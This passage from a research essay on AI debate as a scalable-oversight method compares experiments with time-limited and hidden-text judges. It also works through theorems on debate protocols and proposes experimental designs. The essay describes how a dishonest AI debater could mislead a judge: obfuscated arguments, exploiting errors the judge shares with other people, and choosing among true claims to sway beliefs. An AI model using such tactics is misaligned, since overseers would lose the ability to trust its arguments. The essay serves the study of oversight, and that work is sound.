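Hiding the text therefore makes it easy for debate to do better than no help. Even in consultancies, Michael and colleagues' judges scored 24 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Unaided judges can do somewhat better than guessing, since people in Khan and colleagues' study scored 60% from the question and answers alone, but that still leaves plenty of room for improvement.

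Accuracy can also make help look more useful than it was. Under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, an undecided judge who stops at once scores −1. With human experts, the average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. With GPT-4, it was −1.20 in debates and −1.16 in consultancies. Only human debate scored better than stopping at once, because judges in the other conditions lost points for extra rounds and were too confident when they were wrong. By this measure, help can fail even when the judge starts out knowing nothing.

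Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy rather than relying on the easier comparison with guessing. Neither timed study included consultancy, so there is no corresponding result for timed judges.

Debate can beat consultancy without beating no help at all, because a lone adviser who is often wrong can make a judge less accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found this harm in people judging claims about COVID-19. Among those who began with mainstream beliefs, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate finished 15.2 points ahead, but about half of that lead came from consultancy making judges less accurate.

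Something similar could have happened with the timed judges. If a consultant had lowered the October judges' accuracy from 75% to 65%, their 72% to 73% accuracy with arguments would have looked like a success for debate. Nobody knows whether a consultant would have had that effect. Judges who can see the story might be hard to mislead, in which case debate would have had no advantage over consultancy either.

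Some versions of consultancy are fairer than the usual one. Elasky and colleagues let the adviser defend its own answer, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer but the two sides do not respond to each other. A study of models trained to debate found that double consultancy was its strongest baseline. The April study's arguments had much the same form, so by later standards the study tested something closer to double consultancy than to debate.

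Summaries of this research can obscure a change in what debate is being compared with. Carro and colleagues write that early debates on QuALITY did not improve judges' accuracy, whereas debate outperformed consultancy once the text was hidden. Both statements are correct, but the first compares debate with judging without arguments, and the second compares it with a single adviser. They also describe the early experiments as "short debates without full information access", although the writers had read the whole passage and the judges could look at any part of it until time ran out.

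### What remains of the contrast

The studies may not conflict on whether arguments help. In both timed studies, judges did slightly better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments. Michael and colleagues never gave judges quotes without arguments, so some of debate's advantage could have come from the quotes an opponent added.

The choice of comparison cannot explain the whole difference, though. If the October judges had decided each abstention with a coin toss, those who saw arguments would have been right about 76% of the time. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 84% of the time in debates, with less access to the story. Michael and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because the questions differed. Still, a timed judge could always have ignored the passage and decided from the quotes and arguments, as a hidden-text judge must. Either Michael and colleagues'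 debates were more informative, their judges were better, or the time limit kept the timed judges from using what they read well.

The time limit may have caused debate to fail because it restricted the judge's time with the arguments as well as with the story. A judge who cannot read the text can still think about the arguments for as long as necessary. This explanation is more plausible for the 90-second study than for the five-minute one.

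The contrast is therefore poor evidence that debate needs a judge who lacks information. In the timed studies, a few hundred words of argument did not measurably help judges who already had the story and the best quotes from both sides. Michael and colleagues show that judges without the story probably did better with skilled debaters on opposing sides than with one skilled adviser who might be lying. Both findings can be true of debate, and neither implies that using the other restriction would have changed the result.

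The pilot for the October study nearly compared the restrictions directly. The 32 judges first answered with no passage and no time limit, using either quotes alone or quotes and arguments. They answered again after the second round, and a third time with up to five minutes to look at the passage. Parrish and colleagues used these judgments to choose their judges and set the time limit. Because every judge saw the passage last, the pilot could not cleanly separate the effect of seeing it from that of having already thought about the question.

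A better experiment would use the same questions and recorded debates for everyone. It would randomly assign judges to a time limit or a hidden text, and give them no help, quotes alone, a consultancy or a debate. If debate beat consultancy by about ten points under both restrictions, the apparent conflict between the studies would come from their different baselines. If it did so only when the text was hidden, Michael and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference like theirs, the experiment would need about 250 judgments in each condition. It would need roughly twice as many to show that debate's advantage differed between the restrictions.

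## What the judge can check alone under each restriction

Experiments so far have not separated the effect of a time limit from the effect of a hidden text. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives another way to compare them. Researchers have proved several theorems about debates in which the judge is far weaker than the debaters, and each proof must specify exactly what the judge may read and compute. If one of the restrictions produces a judge like the one in these proofs, experiments with that restriction come closer to testing the theorems.

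### A judge who can take only a limited number of steps

Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters have no such limit. Given a yes-or-no question q, Alice makes a statement x₀ in favour of "yes", Bob replies with x₁ in favour of "no", and they continue in turn. H then reads the question and the whole debate, and returns 1 if Alice has won. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when

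∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts.

Longer debates let an equally limited judge settle harder questions. Alone, the judge can answer only questions that a computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P). One statement from one debater extends this to NP, the class of questions whose solutions are easy to check. Debates in which the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question extend it to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge reaches the right answer in such a debate if both debaters play optimally.

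In their example, Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge can't test a trillion numbers, so Alice also says how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice and Bob halve that range in the same way, and after 40 halvings only one number remains. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime, and to add and subtract.

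This judge sees the whole question, and mathematical facts, such as whether a number is prime, can't be hidden from him the way a source text can. The debaters know the answer only because they can compute more, so he is short of computation, like a judge with a time limit. When a question is too large to show him in full, the debaters must still be able to reveal genuine pieces of it, as in the photograph game.

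Real debaters do not have unlimited computing power, and nobody can write down human judgment as a program. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses both problems. Its honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited time. The paper treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no without showing how it reached the answer. During training, the debaters predict what people would say, and only the verifier (the theorists' term for the judge) consults actual people.

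One motivating example is a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but developers can't pay lawyers to read every long contract the model writes in training. In the most efficient version of the protocol, one debater writes out all the reasoning, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the verifier checks only that step. If the reasoning has T steps and each question to the oracle has length l, the verifier's time grows in proportion to l log T. The number of questions to people stays constant as T grows.

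The verifier receives the same input as the debaters. The theorems cover only reasoning that people could have checked by reading all of it, so they assume an overseer who is short of time. They don't cover a judge who couldn't follow the reasoning even with unlimited time.

### How few bits the judge has to read

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge must actually look at. Let f be a function that gives a yes-or-no answer for every input of n bits. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that a verifier must inspect to decide every case correctly, in the best possible debate protocol, when the honest debater plays well. The bits can come from the input or from the debaters' statements, and the verifier can choose each one after seeing the last. The statements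 themselves can be as long as the debaters like. (One line of the definition describes the input as unknown to the debaters, but the proofs have them respond to it.)

The main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE where the computer also gets a hint of polynomial length, which can depend on the input's length but not its content. The problems that efficient debates can decide are exactly those that a verifier can decide by inspecting O(log n) bits, meaning at most some constant times log n.

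The proof works like the contract example. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in the judge's own calculation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. If there are m operations, the verifier reads about log₂ m bits to find the one Bob chose, then three more to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. This is optimistic for harder problems, since a calculation with n² operations on an n-bit input would raise their upper bound to 43, which is still very few.

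The paper also proves that if the answer can depend on any bit of an n-bit input, the verifier needs at least log₂ n queries. This is because ℓ queries can lead to at most 2^ℓ different places, and every bit of the input has to be one of them.

A related proof, about verifiers who can make random choices, shows why. Suppose two stories differ in a single word and have different answers. In a debate about the first story, the liar can argue exactly as an honest debater would about the second. If the debaters swap roles for the second story, the two debates can be word for word the same. A verifier who doesn't look at the word that differs will give the same verdict both times, and one verdict will be wrong. So a verifier who can't see any of the input gains nothing from debate, however good the honest debater is.

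### A disagreement about one word

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how often the name Si occurs in a 6,000-word story. Alice says 40 times and Bob says 39. The judge doesn't have time to count. (He also has no search function, which would settle the matter in seconds.)

Alice says the first 3,000 words contain the name 22 times and the rest contain it 18 times. Bob says 22 and 17. The judge checks that each debater's numbers add up, then follows the half they disagree about. If they disagreed about both halves, he could follow either, because an honest debater would be right about both. The debaters keep halving the disputed part, to 1,500 words, then 750, then 375. After at most 13 splits, only one word is left, since 2¹³ = 8,192 is more than 6,000. Alice now says word number 4,217 is "Si", and Bob says it isn't.

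A timed judge looks at word 4,217 and decides. If each split takes five seconds, he needs a little over a minute, within the 90 seconds that Parrish and colleagues allowed. Reading the whole story would take roughly 18 to 36 minutes.

A hidden-text judge can follow the same 13 splits and check the same sums, but he can't look at the disputed word. Everything he has seen fits a story with "Si" there and 40 occurrences as well as one with "so" there and 39. The debate has narrowed the dispute from 6,000 words to one, but he is still only 50% sure of the answer, and more time wouldn't help him.

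A certified quote can settle the dispute only if the system certifies the quote's position as well as its wording. Both debaters agree that "Si" occurs at least 39 times in the story, so a genuine quote of "Si" without its position does not show what word 4,217 is.

### When the honest debater cannot find the error

Bob could steer the judge to the right word because he had counted the names in each half. If only one word was wrong and he had chosen halves at random, he would have reached it about once in several thousand attempts, which is no better than picking a word at random.

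Debaters who have read a short story can usually find the relevant passage, but finding the flaw in a difficult proof may take far more work than writing the proof. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument so complicated that the honest debater can't find the error. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that avoids the problem for some arguments. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. All parties have agreed beforehand on how the smaller claims determine the answer. Bob can then either show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, in which case she loses, or pick one of the smaller claims at random and continue the debate about it. After d such rounds, a person judges the claim that remains.

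Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, Bob gives each smaller claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. He then picks each claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim, so over d rounds

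P(Alice loses) ≥ ρ^(−d)

as long as ρ is no higher in any round.

For example, suppose Alice supports a statistical assumption by claiming that two-thirds of published papers endorse it, when a majority would be enough. If most papers don't endorse it, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all papers. If Bob picks one of her cited papers at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim (1/6 divided by 2/3), so ρ = 4. If she claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. A single error can also defeat an argument that needs every step to be right. The count of names is close to this, since an error in either half makes the total wrong.

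The protocol is "instance-optimal". Li and colleagues prove that if each round has sensitivity of at least ρ, any checker who is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d queries to human judgment, as long as human judgment remains a black box. Even so, with ρ = 4 and five rounds, a single run guarantees only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so the debaters would have to repeat it thousands of times.

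The table compares the judges in the four models.

| Model | What limits the judge | Whether the judge can reach the input | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Polynomial time | Yes | The winner, after reading the debate |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | Time and the number of human judgments | Yes | One disputed step |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | The number of bits inspected | Yes, any bit | One disputed operation |
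| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Direct judgment of only the last small claim | Yes | Whether that claim is true |

A timed judge fits this table, and a judge with no access to the text at all does not.

### How certified quotes give a judge access to a hidden text

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of certified quotes. The system highlighted the quotes in yellow and listed them beside the debate in story order, so the judge could see how they fitted together.

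If debaters can quote any part of the text and the system certifies each quote's position, a hidden-text judge can decide the dispute about word 4,217, because the honest debater can quote it. The judge still can't look at a passage that neither debater mentions, but the protocols in the proofs don't require this. In the 2026 proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for instance, the verifier only checks the operation that Bob points to. With certified quotes, a hidden-text judge can therefore do nearly everything the theory requires of a judge who has the text.

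Certified quotes therefore turn a gap in knowledge into a problem of choosing evidence. The average story in Michael and colleagues' study has 27,700 characters, so a debater can choose from more than 27,000 different 250-character excerpts to show the judge. The outcome then depends on whether the honest debater finds the right excerpt and whether the judge understands why it matters. Searching for it takes computation, which may be why poor use of evidence by the honest debater was the most common problem in the debates that the judges got wrong.

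The lack of a quote can also be evidence. If one debater says a character lied but never quotes the lie, the judge can conclude that the character probably didn't lie. Irving and colleagues use the same reasoning in their photograph game, where a debater who could disprove a claim by revealing a pixel, but doesn't, in effect concedes the claim.

In Michael and colleagues' study, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average, while pairs of human debaters revealed only 3.5% and left judges better informed. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant has to back up everything with quotes. A failure to refute a claim supports it only if the opponent is competent. Judges who don't trust the debaters' skill could demand positive proof of every claim, but this would make debate less powerful.

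Certifying evidence doesn't make the choice of evidence neutral. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that even when a debate ends in the right verdict, the debaters may have had several sets of true claims to choose from, and could have chosen among them to influence what else the judge believes.

A single word also rarely settles a question about a story. In the dispute about Si Pond's humility, both sides could quote real lines from the story, and the judge had to decide which line showed humility more clearly.

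### Which real tasks have an equivalent

Michael and colleagues expect debates on other subjects to need other kinds of certified evidence. They suggest running the code in debates about programs, linking to web pages for open-ended questions, and perhaps doing experiments to settle scientific disputes. Formal proofs would be another kind. In the cases in the table, the judge still has something to decide after seeing the evidence.

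| Subject of the dispute | Evidence that a debater cannot easily fake | What the judge still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| What a program does with a given input | A test run | Whether the user wanted that result |
| Whether a step in a formal proof is valid | A proof checker such as Lean | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| What a document contains | A verified quote | Whether the document is right and the quote is in context |
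| How a physical system behaves | An experiment by someone neutral | Whether the experiment measured the right thing |

The splitting method works particularly well for programs. If Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a billion-step calculation, they can compare its state halfway through, then halfway through the disputed half, and so on. After 30 splits they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. But Irving and colleagues warn that this fails for simulations with random events. A liar could choose the events so that each step looked plausible on its own but the final result was extremely unlikely.

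Debaters can also split some knowledge from large numbers of cases. Suppose two debaters disagree about the average recovery time in ten million patient records. They can compare averages for smaller groups, halving the group each time, and reach a single record after 24 splits. The judge needs to understand how they define the groups, and someone has to guarantee that the records are genuine.

The judge can't check a prediction alone when the system has learned a pattern from the records but can't describe it. For example, the system may use thousands of small signs, none of which means much by itself, to predict that a patient will recover slowly. Showing the judge a few of the original records wouldn't settle whether the prediction is right, and the system may no longer have access to them.

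Tacit expertise is similar. An experienced doctor may feel that a patient is seriously ill although every measurement is normal. If another doctor disagrees, the two may have no smaller claim to argue about and nothing to quote. A certified record of each doctor's past diagnoses would help the judge decide whom to trust. But the two sides in an AI debate are often copies of one model, in which case they have the same record.

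A hidden-text judge without certified quotes represents these cases better than one with them, because the overseer has to choose between claims without being able to check either. The theorems don't help such a judge. Extra time may not help either, since the judge could examine the patient all day and still miss what the doctor noticed. Most experiments with hidden texts include certified quotes, so they mainly represent tasks such as checking programs and documents, where someone could show the overseer the decisive evidence.

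### When the judge gets the last check wrong

Splitting reduces the judge's work to one small final check, but in all of these results the whole verdict depends on that check. In the name example, he has to recognise "Si" when he sees it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for some disagreement between people. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out a study and estimates a 75% chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in that study. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if close to 75% of them find the flaw. The number of human judgments grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in people's answers can affect the final conclusion. If K stays constant, the number doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

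A constant number of human judgments can still be large. The published protocol takes 192d² log 100 samples to check a disputed step, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 20 million human judgments. A tighter proof could presumably reduce this number a great deal, but the theorem is better evidence of how the number of judgments grows than of how many would be needed in practice.

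Errors that people share are a bigger problem. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that "Si's" doesn't count as an occurrence of "Si", but judges every other word correctly. A dishonest debater who knows this can leave one "Si's" out of the count and let the splits lead to that word. The judge will then be wrong every time, even though he would almost always be right about a word chosen at random. If three judges each made independent errors 10% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, but a vote doesn't help when all three misunderstand the same word.

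In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results could extend to an oracle that answers some questions wrongly. The October 2026 protocol still assumes an oracle that is always right. Li and colleagues prevent Alice from relying on very sensitive arguments, but a judge's mistakes can still matter. Bob chooses which smaller claim to pursue, so a dishonest Bob could choose the one true claim that the judge will wrongly reject.

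The judge may also be unable to make the final check. Irving and colleagues hope that people can sometimes check logic without understanding its subject. In their example from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, the debaters agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree only about whether the free functor is therefore unique. Someone who has never heard of functors can see that it is. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this uncomfortable, because a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical, and much human reasoning doesn't reduce to steps of this kind.

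In Michael and colleagues' study, judges sometimes missed a clear argument from the honest debater even without a strict time limit, and a judge with 90 seconds would probably miss more.

The theorems therefore only partly support time limits. They describe a judge who could check any part of the input but has too few steps to check it all, much like a judge under a time limit. However, the theorems limit how much the judge reads and assume that the final check is reliable, while a time limit also rushes the final check. An experiment closer to the theory would let judges open only a few short passages but give them as long as they needed to think about each one.

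The proofs also give some support to hiding the text and certifying quotes, provided that debaters can quote any passage and establish where it comes from. An unhurried judge is then closer to the reliable judge in the proofs than a judge under a time limit is. Without certified evidence, the proof about two nearly identical stories is a direct reason to doubt that debate will work.

None of the QuALITY experiments tested these protocols, because their debaters argued freely and never had to narrow the dispute step by step. Their results are therefore not evidence for or against the theorems. The theorems would give no guarantee under either restriction if the overseer of a superhuman system could not reliably make the last small check.

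## How large each gap is and how it can be varied

An experimenter can set time and quotation limits exactly, for example by giving a judge 60 or 120 seconds, or by letting debaters quote 250 or 500 characters. Ability is harder to set. Carro and colleagues ranked their judges by benchmark leaderboards and acknowledge that this is a limited measure. Even an exact time or quotation limit often doesn't match the actual size of the gap, because judges may stop early, debaters may quote less than the rules allow, and a judge may already know the story.

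### How much of the story reaches the judge

One way to put both restrictions on the same scale is to ask what share of the story each judge sees. For a timed judge this depends on reading speed. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English at 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. (*No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* reports a similar average of 252.) The share is then

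share of story = reading speed × time / length of story

The table applies this to a 5,000-word story. Its 40-second column uses the time limit that Pang and colleagues gave the hurried readers who helped them sort QuALITY's questions.

| Reading speed | 40 seconds | 90 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 238 words a minute (non-fiction) | 3.2% | 7.1% | 23.8% |
| 260 words a minute (fiction) | 3.5% | 7.8% | 26.0% |
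| 450 words a minute (skimming) | 6.0% | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| 650 words a minute (scanning for a word) | 8.7% | 19.5% | 65.0% |

The last two speeds are older estimates by the reading researcher Carver. They may be too high, since Carver put ordinary reading at 300 words a minute, and Brysbaert finds no evidence that people have a separate speed for skimming.

The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates saw 3.5% of the story on average, or about 175 words. That is roughly half of what a judge can read in 90 seconds and a seventh of what they can read in five minutes.

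The larger difference is who chooses the words the judge reads. A timed judge has to choose before knowing which passage matters, whereas a hidden-text judge sees passages chosen by debaters who have read the whole story. Pang and colleagues' hurried readers could read about 3.5% of a story at normal speed, the same share as the debate judges saw. On every question that Michael and colleagues used, most of the hurried readers chose the wrong answer, while the debate judges were right 84% of the time. This comparison favors debate, because the hurried readers had four options rather than two, and because the questions were classed as hard only because those readers failed them. Still, 175 words picked by an informed person probably help a judge much more than 175 words that a hurried reader happens to find.

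Seeing more text did not make Michael and colleagues' judges more accurate. In consultancies with human experts, judges saw 5.8% of the story, all chosen by one side, and were less accurate than in human debates. GPT-4's rate of quotation implies that judges saw only about 1.7% of the story in its debates and 2.6% in its consultancies, yet their accuracy was between that of the two human conditions.

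In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked model judges to find errors in AI-written text and varied how much of the source material the judges saw. A judge that saw only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its recall, the share of real errors that it found. When the researchers placed the true source among ten irrelevant documents, recall fell by 2 to 5 percentage points.

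Two models answered a set of questions with none, half or all of the material they needed. One model's accuracy rose from 31.6% with no material to 78.0% with half and 92.6% with all of it. The other's rose from 44.6% to 81.2% to 94.8%. For both, half the material gave roughly three-quarters of the improvement. With irrelevant material, both models scored about 20%, lower than with no material.

If stories work the same way, a hidden-text judge who has seen the right tenth of a story is hardly at a disadvantage. A tenth is about 2,800 characters, and under Michael and colleagues' rules the two debaters together could quote that much in six rounds. However, Kumar and colleagues selected passages for their closeness to the claims being examined, whereas in a debate one of the people choosing passages wants the judge to get the answer wrong.

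### Limits that may not bind

In Parrish and colleagues' first study, most judges did not use their full 90 seconds. The median time was 69 seconds with the passage alone and less than a minute in the other two conditions. Accuracy was virtually the same in pilots with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate than those who spent less.

The pay may have restricted these judges more than the clock did. They earned $0.15 for each question and another $0.40 if they were right, so for a judge who takes s seconds and is right a fraction a of the time,

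hourly pay = (3,600 / s) × (0.15 + 0.40a)

A judge who took 60 seconds and was right 65% of the time would earn $24.60 an hour. One who used all 90 seconds would earn $22.00 even with a perfect record. Adding 20 seconds to each question for reading the options before the clock starts would lower these figures to $18.45 and $18.00. As long as more questions were available, judges never earned more by using the full time.

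Parrish and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that even 120 seconds may be so short that people rush as much as they would with 60. At the average reading speed for fiction, a person could read only 5% to 10% of a story under their three limits. Accuracy must rise at some longer limit, because careful readers with no limit answer about nine in ten hard questions correctly. The pilots probably tested only limits so short that extra time made little difference to accuracy.

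For their second study, Parrish and colleagues chose a time limit that judges would rarely reach. In the pilot, their 16 best judges first read the opening arguments or quotes without a limit, which took a median of 73 seconds. The second round took 56 seconds. They then had up to five minutes with the passage and used a median of 117 seconds, enough to read about a tenth of the story. Three-quarters of these judgments took no more than 101 seconds for the opening round and 195 seconds for the passage. The researchers added these two figures to get a limit of about five minutes, because they wanted judges to have enough time even on long or difficult questions. The result may therefore reflect how judges perform when they decide when to stop looking, more than how they perform when they run out of time.

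Quote limits don't always restrict debaters. Michael and colleagues' human debaters used 362 of the 500 characters available to the two sides in each round, and GPT-4 used 127. A higher limit would probably have changed little for GPT-4, which was bad at finding new evidence to quote.

A time limit also creates a larger gap for judges who get more help, which counts against debate. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, two arguments and the usual number of quotes, all at full length, come to about 2,200 characters. Reading them takes roughly 90 seconds, which is all the time allowed. A judge who read all this help carefully would have had no time left for the story, while a judge who got no help could spend the full 90 seconds on it.

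Experimenters can check whether a time limit is keeping judges from the answer by relaxing it and seeing whether the unaided baseline rises. For stories of this length, limits of two, five, ten and twenty minutes would be more informative than 60, 90 and 120 seconds, as long as the pay gave judges a reason to use the time.

### Designs that mix the two restrictions

Experiments with hidden text have some time pressure built in. Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY's hard subset, which contains only questions that most readers in a group got wrong under time pressure. A quick search tends to fail on these questions, so having someone point to the right passage should be especially useful. Debate might help less with questions that a quick search can answer.

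Sorting questions by the failures of five people is also imprecise. A question that hurried readers have a 50% chance of getting right has an even chance of entering the hard subset. A new group of hurried readers would therefore do better on the hard questions than the original group did. Researchers who want to know how a timed judge performs on these questions have to test their own judges.

The penalty for each extra round also added some time pressure. Michael and colleagues set it low enough that a judge who was 90% confident would gain from another round if it raised their confidence by just two percentage points. Judges still often stopped too early, and Michael and colleagues suspect this was because the penalty did not account for the time and effort of another round. So these judges, besides being unable to see the story, behaved as if they were short of time.

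Bowman and colleagues' experiment combined a time limit with instructions that restricted reading. Participants had the story in front of them for five minutes but were told not to read it from start to finish. The story was there for the AI assistant to read and for participants to skim or spot-check. The instructions also said that five minutes would usually be too short to read everything and that participants would have to ask the assistant for help. Participants may have followed these instructions and read less than they had time for, in which case their unaided scores understate how well people can do with five minutes to read.

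### Judges who already know the story

A judge who can't see the source text may still know the answer. Researchers call this leakage, and it is mainly a problem when the judge is a language model, because its training data may include the story. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4's training data probably included the stories they used. This did not affect their results, because GPT-4 was only a debater and the judges were people.

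Leakage makes an oversight method look less useful than it is. Suppose the judge already knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses between two options on the rest. The unaided baseline is

u = k + (1 − k)/2

so k = 2u − 1. A judge who scores 67% without any text or arguments, as the blind judge in Anthropic's 2023 research note did, behaves as if it knew about a third of the answers. (Hints in the wording of the options would have the same effect.) If debate gives the judge an accuracy of a on the questions it doesn't know, then

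measured gain = (1 − k)(a − 0.5)

With k at 0.34 and a at 0.80, a real gain of 30 points looks like a gain of about 20. Debate's advantage over consultancy looks smaller by the same proportion.

Michael and colleagues worry more about training. If a judge decides from memory, the arguments don't affect its verdict, and the debaters learn nothing from winning or losing. The researchers suggest training the judge to predict human judgments instead of the correct answers, but doubt that this would solve the problem completely.

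The usual check for whether a model judge remembers the source text is the unaided baseline, on which Khan and colleagues' main model judge scored no better than chance. This suggests that the questions alone did not lead it to recall the stories, but a model with the same score could still remember a story once a debate begins, because a verbatim quote may prompt it to recall what comes next. Researchers could test for this by giving the model one of the quotes and asking it to continue.

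Using unpublished stories is safer. Otherwise, experimenters can ask each judge for an answer before the debate. Carro and colleagues did this, and also let each person judge only one debate so that nobody could carry information from one to the next.

### A judge who can consult a fact-checker

A small, informal experiment from April 2026 avoided leakage by using invented worlds and varied the judge's access to them in steps. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one country's economy relative to its neighbour's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates.

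The debaters could see the description, but the judge could not. The judge was either another copy of the debaters' model or a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. After reading a debate, the judge could ask a fact-checker whether the description supported particular claims. The fact-checker, another copy of the larger model, could see the description and had to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share of debates that the dishonest side won.

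| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% (39 debates) | Not tested |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five questions than with none. The researcher read the debates that the judges got right without the fact-checker but wrong with it, and found two main causes of the decline.

In one kind of error, the judge asked about a claim by the honest side that was true or nearly true, and the fact-checker rejected it. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The description mentioned the payment but not whether anyone disputed it, so the right reply was "not addressed", but the fact-checker answered "no". This kind of error explained about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

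In the other, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest side, the fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge wrongly concluded that the dishonest side had the better argument. This pattern explained about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes.

The fact-checker's errors are partly a fault of the experiment, and a system that certified exact quotes would not make them. Confirming irrelevant facts is more worrying, because it can happen even when the fact-checker is always right. A human judge with time to check only one claim could easily make the same mistake.

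The numbers are also less certain than they would be with 318 independent debates, because each question appears three times. If the three debates on a question usually went the same way, there would be little more than 106 independent cases. The larger judge's rise from 1.9% to 8.8% would then be borderline significant, and the smaller judge's increases could easily be chance. The 0% rate at 20 questions comes from only 39 debates. If the true rate were still 5.3%, the rate measured with five questions, the dishonest side would lose all 39 about one time in eight.

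The larger judge's 98% accuracy without access to the description is also odd. It was not tested without a debate, so nobody knows how often it would have chosen the right answer unaided. In the published example, the argument suggested to the honest side included a year and a percentage, while the one suggested to the dishonest side had no figures. A judge could learn to prefer the side that gives more details.

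Despite these problems, the experiment shows why a partial restriction can be hard to interpret. Allowing one question narrows the gap in knowledge, but the judge must also decide what to ask and what the answer proves. A timed judge who has the story faces the same task.

### Crossing the restrictions with debate and consultancy

Elasky and colleagues observe that debate has failed especially in experiments where nothing is hidden from the judge. To find out whether this explains the failures, researchers would have to vary how much is hidden and keep everything else the same.

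Researchers could first record one debate and two consultancies for each question, with one consultant defending the right answer and the other the wrong one. They would then randomly assign each judge to one of four conditions, combining either a time limit or a hidden text with either a debate or a consultancy. All judges would see the same questions and certified quotes. Judges couldn't ask questions of a recording, but Khan and colleagues' judges did no worse when they couldn't ask questions.

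The clock should run only while the story is on the screen. Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words, which takes around four minutes to read, so a judge with five minutes for both the arguments and the story would have less than a minute for the story. If the clock stops while the judge reads the arguments, the timed and hidden-text judges differ only in their access to the story. Hidden-text judges should not be charged for extra reading, and all judges should be paid by the hour so that no one earns more by hurrying.

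The main result would be the difference between two differences:

D = (debate − consultancy, hidden text) − (debate − consultancy, timed)

Suppose that accuracy with a hidden text is 85% in debates and 75% in consultancies, and that timed judges score 80% in both. Then D is 10 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments needed in each cell is

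n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σp(1 − p) / D²

where p is the accuracy in each cell, and Σ means adding up the four values of p(1 − p). These are 0.1275, 0.1875, 0.16 and 0.16, which add up to 0.635. So

n = 7.84 × 0.635 / 0.10² ≈ 498

Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 500 judgments per cell, or 2,000 across the four cells. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of D, the difference to be detected, so doubling D cuts it to a quarter. With 125 judgments per cell, roughly the size of Michael and colleagues' human conditions, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of 20 points or more. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 2,000 judgments per cell.

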